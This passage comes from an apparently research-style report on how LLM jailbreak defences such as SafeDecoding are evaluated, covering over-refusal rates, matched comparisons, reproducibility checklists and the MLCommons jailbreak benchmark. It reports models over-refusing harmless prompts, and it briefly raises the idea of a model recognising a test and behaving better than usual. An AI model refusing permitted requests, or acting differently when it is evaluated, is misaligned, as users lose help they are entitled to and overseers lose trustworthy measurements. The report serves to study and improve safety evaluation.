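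MT-Bench also isn't designed to detect over-refusal. Beyer and colleagues criticise many papers on defences for testing general ability but not responses to harmless prompts that look sensitive, and Xu and colleagues' paper is an example. This omission can hide a large rise in over-refusal. When Si and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B a safety-oriented system prompt, refusals of harmful requests rose from 98.5% to 100%, while refusals of the benign XSTest prompts rose from 40% to 91%. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on Google's Gemini models, the configuration with the best safety result refused between 74% and 100% of comparable harmless requests.

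To match operating points, researchers run each method at several strengths, record attack success and over-refusal at each, and compare attack success at the same over-refusal rate. Matching is unnecessary if one method dominates the other, meaning it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. Beyer and colleagues argue that researchers should compare attacks at a fixed budget or a fixed success rate unless one dominates, and the same reasoning applies to defences.

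Testing each method at a single setting rarely shows which is better. Mistral-7B refused 90% of harmful requests and 23% of benign ones with the system prompt, compared with 82.5% and 12% with ROSE. Each method does better on one measure, and these figures don't show which would be safer at a 12% refusal rate on benign requests. Speed also affects the choice. On Llama 2, an answer took 19.3 seconds with ROSE, 8.5 with the system prompt and 8.6 with neither. Si and colleagues recommend publishing the full set of best available trade-offs, including latency and memory, instead of one best score.

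Matching also depends on a good measure of over-refusal. A prompting method called SAGE appears to make Mistral-7B refuse every benign XSTest prompt, yet the model scores 9.05 on MT-Bench with SAGE and 8.18 without it. SAGE asks the model for a safety judgement before it answers, and the phrase matcher may have counted wording in that judgement as a refusal. It would be a mistake to weaken SAGE to reach a target refusal rate without first reading a few of the answers.

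### An invented example

The numbers in this example are made up. Method A steers the first few tokens with an expert model. Method B generates several candidates for each segment of the answer and uses a reward model to choose among them. Without a defence, attacks succeed 40% of the time. Computation is measured as a multiple of what the undefended model uses.

Best-of-N belongs in any such comparison, because it is simple and can use whatever computation a more elaborate method uses. Suppose that one harmful request in ten always succeeds, and that for the others each answer has a one in three chance of complying. This gives the 40%. If the reward model always picks a safe answer when there is one, attack success with N answers is

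0.1 + 0.9 × (1/3)ᴺ

or 20% for N = 2 and 11% for N = 4. Ignoring the reward model's own computation, these cost 2× and 4×.

| Comparison | Method A | Method B | Best-of-N |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 6% (over-refusal 20%, cost 1.1×) | 10% (over-refusal 8%, cost 4×) | not tested |
| Over-refusal matched at 8% | 16% (cost 1.1×) | 10% (cost 4×) | 11% (N = 4, cost 4×) |
| Over-refusal 8%, cost at most 2× | 16% (cost 1.1×) | 24% (cost 2×) | 20% (N = 2, cost 2×) |

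Method A leads in the published results because it refuses far more harmless requests. When its strength is reduced so that its over-refusal rate matches B's, the success rate of attacks against it rises to 16%, and B takes the lead. But B needs four times the computation of an undefended model. If B is limited to twice that computation, it can use only a few candidates per segment, and A leads again.

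B looks less impressive when compared with best-of-N. At 4×, B's more elaborate procedure is only one percentage point better than generating four answers, and at 2× it is worse than generating two. Without the best-of-N column, B could accurately report a fall from 40% to 10% and credit its algorithm with an improvement that came mostly from extra computation.

The matching is approximate. An over-refusal rate of 8% measured on 100 harmless prompts has an exact 95% interval of about 3.5% to 15.2%, so two methods that both score 8% may over-refuse at noticeably different rates in use. A reversal like the one between the first two rows is more believable if it also appears when the methods are matched at 6% and 10%. The choice of budget is also a judgement. B or best-of-4 suits a developer whose budget allows 4×, and A suits one whose budget doesn't.

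### Objections to stricter comparisons

Beyer and colleagues discuss several objections to their own position. One is that small experiments let academic groups test ideas quickly with few resources, and that 50 prompts are enough when an effect is large. Fifty prompts are enough for SafeDecoding's main result on Vicuna, but too few to rank two defences that both score below 10%. Beyer and colleagues also mention work showing that 100 well-chosen questions can approximate a model's score on a test of over 15,000. Careful comparisons would then need fewer resources, but the result is for general ability and may not hold for attacks.

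Another objection is that no judge will ever capture a concept as vague as harm, so researchers should keep refining imperfect judges instead of expecting a consistent measure. Beyer and colleagues also consider whether researchers should study the model's internal workings instead of comparing outputs. A capable model might recognise a test and behave better than usual, and then even a perfectly matched comparison of outputs would mislead. But a developer choosing a defence today still has to compare outputs, and a poorly matched comparison would not detect such a model either.

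The most serious objection is that machine learning has progressed despite bad measurements. Image generation improved enormously while researchers relied on scores they knew were biased and at odds with human perception. Safety methods may progress the same way, because good ideas tend to survive repeated testing by many groups. But this argument concerns a field over several years and gives little support to any one table of results. In the meantime, a developer who picks the wrong defence because of an unmatched comparison has to rely on it.

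## Publication rules and reasons for withholding material

Preparing material for release takes time and brings authors little benefit, so whether they release enough for a fair comparison depends partly on what conferences require. Papers on decoding-time methods appear at machine-learning, language-processing and security conferences, all of which have rules or incentives for reproducibility. However, authors can comply and still leave out much of what another team would need to reproduce their results.

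### What conferences require

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, requires every paper to include a checklist of 16 questions and rejects papers without one before review. Authors answer "yes", "no" or "n/a". Reviewers take the answers into account, and the published paper includes them. According to the guidelines on the NeurIPS website in April 2026, a "no" is acceptable with a proper justification and generally isn't grounds for rejection.

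NeurIPS doesn't require authors to release code, only to provide "some reasonable avenue for reproducibility". For a new algorithm, this means that the paper must make clear how to reproduce the algorithm. SafeDecoding's description alone would arguably not meet this requirement, because it omits the rule for handling negative values.

A separate question covers code and data. Authors who answer "yes" should supply the exact command and software environment for their main results, including those of competing methods. "No because the code is proprietary" is an acceptable answer, and reviewers can't reject a paper just for missing code unless the code is central to its contribution. Authors should report their hardware, the compute used by each run and an estimated total. They should also disclose whether the whole project used more compute than the reported experiments, for example because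 some runs failed.

NeurIPS lets authors omit error bars if they "would be too computationally expensive". This reason doesn't suit safety experiments well. For an attack success rate, an exact confidence interval over the prompts can be calculated from the number of prompts and the number of successful attacks, without further runs.

The conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) share a review system, ACL Rolling Review, which has its own form, the *ARR Responsible NLP Research checklist*. For each "yes", authors must name the section that contains the information, and for each "no" they must give a reason or the missing information. Organisers reject submissions that systematically fail to do this, but a justified "no" is again no reason for rejection. The form is more specific than the NeurIPS one in some places. Authors should report the results of their search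 for good settings even if it didn't lead to the best result, and say whether a number comes from a single run, an average or the best of several runs. Xu and colleagues presented SafeDecoding at ACL 2024, so they presumably filled in an earlier version of this form, but fifteen fields in the run record for their main Vicuna result still had to stay empty.

Some security conferences, including USENIX Security, also offer artifact evaluation. A separate committee installs the authors' code, tries to run it and awards badges similar to ACM's. This is more rigorous than a checklist because somebody other than the authors has used the code. The badge would be more useful with a note on whether the committee generated new responses or only recalculated the results from stored ones.

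### Where the checklists came from and whether they work

The current forms go back to a checklist by Joelle Pineau of Facebook AI Research. As Meta AI's *New code completeness checklist and reproducibility updates* recounts, NeurIPS required it for submissions in 2019 and built its first Reproducibility Challenge around it. A checklist for released code followed in 2020. By 2021, NeurIPS asked authors for the exact command and environment, as it still does.

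Older checklists were stricter about tuning than the current NeurIPS one. Version 2.0 of Pineau's *Machine Learning Paper Reproducibility Checklist* covered the range of settings considered and the exact number of training and evaluation runs. ACL's 2021 *Reproducibility Checklist* had similar items. NeurIPS now asks authors to report their settings and how they chose them, but not how many they tried. This omission makes it harder to judge comparisons of decoding-time methods, which are fair only if the tuning effort was similar.

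There is little evidence that checklists change what authors do. Meta AI reports that about 75% of accepted papers at NeurIPS 2019 came with code in their final version. Salunkhe and colleagues classified NeurIPS 2025 papers and found that 77% came with code and data. The definitions differ, but the similar figures suggest that sharing has grown little since 2019. The figures don't show whether the checklist had an effect in its first year, because that would require a comparison with similar papers whose authors had not filled one in.

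The accuracy of the answers is also hard to judge. Most of the failed checks in Dong and colleagues' exercise gave no reason to question the authors, so they don't show how many answers were wrong. Authors can answer "yes" without noticing that a released setting differs from the one in the text, a mismatch that Salunkhe and colleagues found in several papers.

The *Reproducibility guidelines* of MIDL, a medical imaging conference, cite a finding by researchers in Sweden that only 22% of the conference's papers were reproducible. MIDL gives this as a reason for introducing its voluntary checklist, so the figure does not measure the checklist's effect.

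### What the checklists leave out

The table compares the two checklists with the needs of a decoding-time experiment. "No" means that the checklist has no specific question, although a careful author could include the information under a general one.

| Information | NeurIPS | ACL Rolling Review |
|---|---|---|
| Settings of the method | yes | yes |
| Results for all settings tried | no | yes |
| Tuning effort for competing methods | no | no |
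| Version of the judge | only as part of "existing assets" | only as part of evaluation packages |
| Instructions to the judge | for human raters only | for human raters only |
| Chat template and system prompt | no | no |
| Batch size | no | no |
| Model outputs | no | no |
| Compute for the whole project | yes | yes |
| Overhead compared with the undefended model | no | no |

Some of these gaps are unavoidable in a form that also has to suit theorists and image researchers. But they affect even thorough authors, as a decoding-time experiment outside safety shows. *Cross-Dialect Generalization Without Retraining* (Rath, 2026) tests a method that makes a small model write valid compiler code. The paper includes a completed NeurIPS checklist, whose answers point to exact software versions, the number of retries allowed, a file with every generated program and a script for each table. Rath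 also reran the competing models with the small model's longer output limit, and none of their average scores moved by more than 0.2 percentage points.

The description of the experimental protocol still lacks a batch size. The answer on compute gives a total of about 20 days of inference, but it is unclear whether this includes discarded runs, which NeurIPS asks about.

Rath's judge was also more stable than any judge of harmfulness. It was a program that checks whether code is valid, and a version about 16 months newer gave the same result on all 230 reference programs that Rath retested from the main benchmarks. A safety paper therefore needs to include more information about its judge than either form requires.

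### The MLCommons benchmark

Even a complete checklist leaves the design of the experiment to its authors. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, try to fix the whole procedure instead. MLCommons is a consortium that develops AI benchmarks, and this one measures how much less safe a model becomes under jailbreak attacks. It works as follows:

1. The team ranks suitable open models by their downloads from Hugging Face over the previous month. It takes at most one per developer in each of two size classes.
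2. It runs about 12,000 public prompts on 12 models and keeps those that drew an unsafe response from at least two. It then ranks these by how many models responded safely.
3. From the top 75 prompts in each of 11 hazard categories, two reviewers choose 24, which makes 264 in total.
4. Each model answers these prompts in plain form and under attacks drawn from existing work, with the same generation settings.
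5. An automated judge rates from 0 to 2 how far a response treats the harmful behaviour as acceptable, and separately how much practical help it gives. In nine categories, a 2 on either scale makes the response unsafe. For privacy and sexual content, only the second scale counts.

The main result is the resilience gap, the share of safe responses without an attack minus the share under attack. Across eight models and 11 attacks, unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, a gap of 7.57 percentage points. The gap was negative for three of the larger models, which appeared safer under attack. Maple and colleagues can't yet say why. The models may have recognised the attacks or failed to understand the altered prompts, or the judge may have failed to decode the responses.

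Written rules make mistakes easier to spot. Models that help to create the attacks are not supposed to be among those tested, but the team discovered after the runs that one attack had used Qwen2.5-7B, which was also under test. The team kept the result and calculated the largest possible effect. If R is the model's unsafe rate over all 11 attacks and the affected attack always succeeded, the rate for the other ten is

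(11R − 1)/10 = R − (1 − R)/10

If R were 40%, an invented figure, removing the attack would lower the rate by at most six points. Maple and colleagues say the model's grade would stay the same.

The judge is a bigger problem. Maple and colleagues tested it on 859 responses that people had labelled. It marked 37.9% of the safe responses as unsafe and missed 16.4% of the unsafe ones. At these error rates, it would mark at least 37.9% of any model's responses as unsafe, even if they were all safe. But the benchmark's overall unsafe rate under attack is only 18.65%, and the highest average for any type of attack is 35.7%, so the error rates can't apply to the benchmark's responses as a whole. Perhaps the labelled responses were harder to judge than most. Maple and colleagues warn against reading the absolute rates as precise, but readers can't work out the true ones because neither the responses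 nor the judge's full configuration is public.

The same procedure requires only prompts and responses, so a researcher could in principle use it to test a base model with and without a decoding-time method. However, it does not measure over-refusal. Maple and colleagues recommend reading the scores alongside measures of capability, but SafeDecoding would still need a separate test on harmless prompts.

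### The case for restricted release

MLCommons publishes the scoring rules, the judge's error rates, each model's overall result, and averages for each hazard and type of attack. It withholds the names of the attacks, the altered prompts, the code that produces them, and the models and instructions that make up the judge. It stores the complete evidence for authorised auditors and trusted researchers.

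Maple and colleagues give two main reasons for withholding material. Publishing exact prompts makes misuse easier, especially against open models, because developers can't repair copies that people have already downloaded. It also weakens the benchmark, since developers can train on public prompts or tune a model to score well with a public judge, which raises scores without improving safety. Because nobody can recall published material, the team considered the worst realistic harm from each release instead of the typical one.

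They also withhold results for each model in each hazard category because they can't yet attach reliable margins of error to them. Without an attack, each result would rest on 24 responses, so one response would change it by 4.2 percentage points.

Several measures can reduce what outsiders lose when material is withheld. Under gated access, researchers apply to see the material and agree to conditions. Authors can also publish a hash of each restricted file, which lets a reviewer who later receives the file confirm that it hasn't changed. A hash doesn't show whether the prompts are good. It is better to hash the complete file, because hashing short prompts one by one would let people test guesses against them. A third party can also rerun the experiment and publish only the numerical results.

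These measures work only if outsiders use them. So far, one of MLCommons' own member organisations has reviewed the attack code under controlled access, which is useful but isn't an independent rerun.

### The case for full release

JailbreakBench, another jailbreak benchmark, takes the opposite approach by making open release a condition for submitting results. Maple and colleagues describe how its creators put reproducibility first, with a fixed set of harmful requests, shared evaluation settings and public attack prompts. Anyone can rerun an attack or test a new defence against it without asking permission. This matters most to critics, who may not want to depend on approval from the people they are criticising.

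Under the ethics code in the NeurIPS conference handbook (2026), authors should release models with a high risk of misuse only with safeguards, and should also provide enough information for others to reproduce their results. The code has no rule for which principle takes priority when they conflict.

The choice affects who can check which claims:

| Claim | Full release | Restricted release by MLCommons |
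|---|---|---|
| The overall rate follows from the category rates | anyone | anyone |
| The judge labelled the responses correctly | anyone | authorised reviewers |
| The altered prompts still make the original requests | anyone | authorised reviewers |
| A new defence does better under the same attacks | anyone with the hardware | only with MLCommons' help |
| A newer model does well without having trained on the prompts | hard to establish | easier to defend |

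The first claim is true for MLCommons, since the 11 published baseline rates average 11.08%. Readers can also work out that the lowest rate, 1.56% for violent crimes, means three responses out of 192.

In most experiments on a defence, there is reason to withhold only a small part of the material. The method's code, the expert's weights, the run records, the verdicts and the answers to harmless prompts carry little risk. The risky items are the attack prompts and the harmful answers, most of which come from the undefended model. If the prompts and the model are already public, anyone can generate similar answers, so withholding the answers protects little. The case for withholding is stronger for answers about weapons capable of mass harm and for new attack prompts that work on many models. The concern that models will be trained on the prompts applies mainly to benchmarks that people will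 use for years, and less to a single paper.

Authors who restrict access to their outputs should apply the same restrictions to both sides of a comparison. If Xu and colleagues released only SafeDecoding's refusals, readers could check the 4% attack success rate with the defense but not the 100% rate without it.

### Closed models

Researchers cannot test every method on closed models, which are available only through the developer's service. SafeDecoding needs the token probabilities of both models at the start of each answer, but commercial services often return only text or the probabilities of a few top tokens, so outside researchers would need the company's cooperation to test it. They can apply Best-of-N to almost any model because it needs only complete answers.

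Researchers with limited access to a model sometimes use a substitute method, which may perform quite differently. In Rath's experiments, the software that ran several competing models couldn't block invalid tokens during generation, so Rath let those models finish an answer, rejected it if it was invalid and allowed up to five retries. To measure the effect, Rath also ran the small model this way on one of the tests, and its success rate fell from 52.0% to 24.5%. A team that has to approximate a method on a closed model could similarly compare both versions on an open one.

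Maple and colleagues left closed models out of their first version because they wanted to control who keeps the test prompts, and because the terms of some services may prohibit adversarial testing. They still lost two of their ten selected open models because the hosting company changed its offering before the tests were complete. Another team could download those two models and run them elsewhere, whereas nobody outside the company can run a closed model after it is retired.

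NeurIPS accepts that access to a closed model may be limited, for example to registered users, as long as other researchers have some path to reproducing or verifying the results. That path can disappear after publication if the model becomes unavailable. Authors can preserve some evidence by saving every complete response with its date, the settings and the model version that the service reported. Others can still rescore those responses, but they can't try new prompts or a different defence.

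Readers also have to trust that the responses came from the named model. Depositing the file of responses in a public archive on the day of the experiment proves that it existed then, but not where the text came from. The evidence would be more convincing if a second team ran some of the same prompts while the model was still available. Authors who have a choice should include at least one open model, so that others can still repeat part of the experiment.

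### Who does the work

Detailed disclosure is harder for a doctoral student than for a company with its own engineers. Stricter rules could push small groups out of the field or lead them to test fewer models.

Automatic logging removes much of this work. Rath, the sole author, ran every experiment on a laptop and released a file with one line per prompt and run, containing the raw output, the retries and the verdict. Once a program writes such a file, recording the batch size or the software version as well takes almost no extra work. Rath's experiment was an easy case, though, because the harmless outputs needed no access controls and the judging needed no human raters.

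Human labels remain expensive even for large organisations. Nine people labelled the first 40 responses for the MLCommons benchmark, but a single reviewer labelled the other 819. Expecting more than that from a small group for every experiment would be unreasonable. Conferences could require all authors to provide everything a program can log, and ask for extensive human labelling only when the main claim depends on close calls by the judge.

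Checking other people's work also takes time, and researchers have had few places to publish the results. NeurIPS is trying to change this by making the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge an official track of its December 2026 conference. NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* invites both confirmations and failed replications if the journal TMLR has already accepted the study. The original work must have appeared in 2025 or later, so a new test of SafeDecoding alone wouldn't qualify.
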